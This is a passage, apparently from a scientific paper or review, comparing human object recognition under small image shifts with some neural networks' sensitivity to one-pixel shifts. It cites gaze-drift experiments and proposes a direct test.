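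The human experiments described here averaged accuracy over many trials and used shifts of a degree or more, so they did not measure whether a one-pixel shift changes a person's answer, the failure that first drew attention to networks. However, Blything and colleagues let gaze wander by up to 1.5° during a trial, almost a third of an object's width, and people still scored up to 98% in the trained position. Such high accuracy would have been unlikely if their recognition had depended on exact alignment as much as some networks' does. A direct test would briefly show people an image twice, either shifted slightly the second time or unchanged, and compare how often their answers change in each case.
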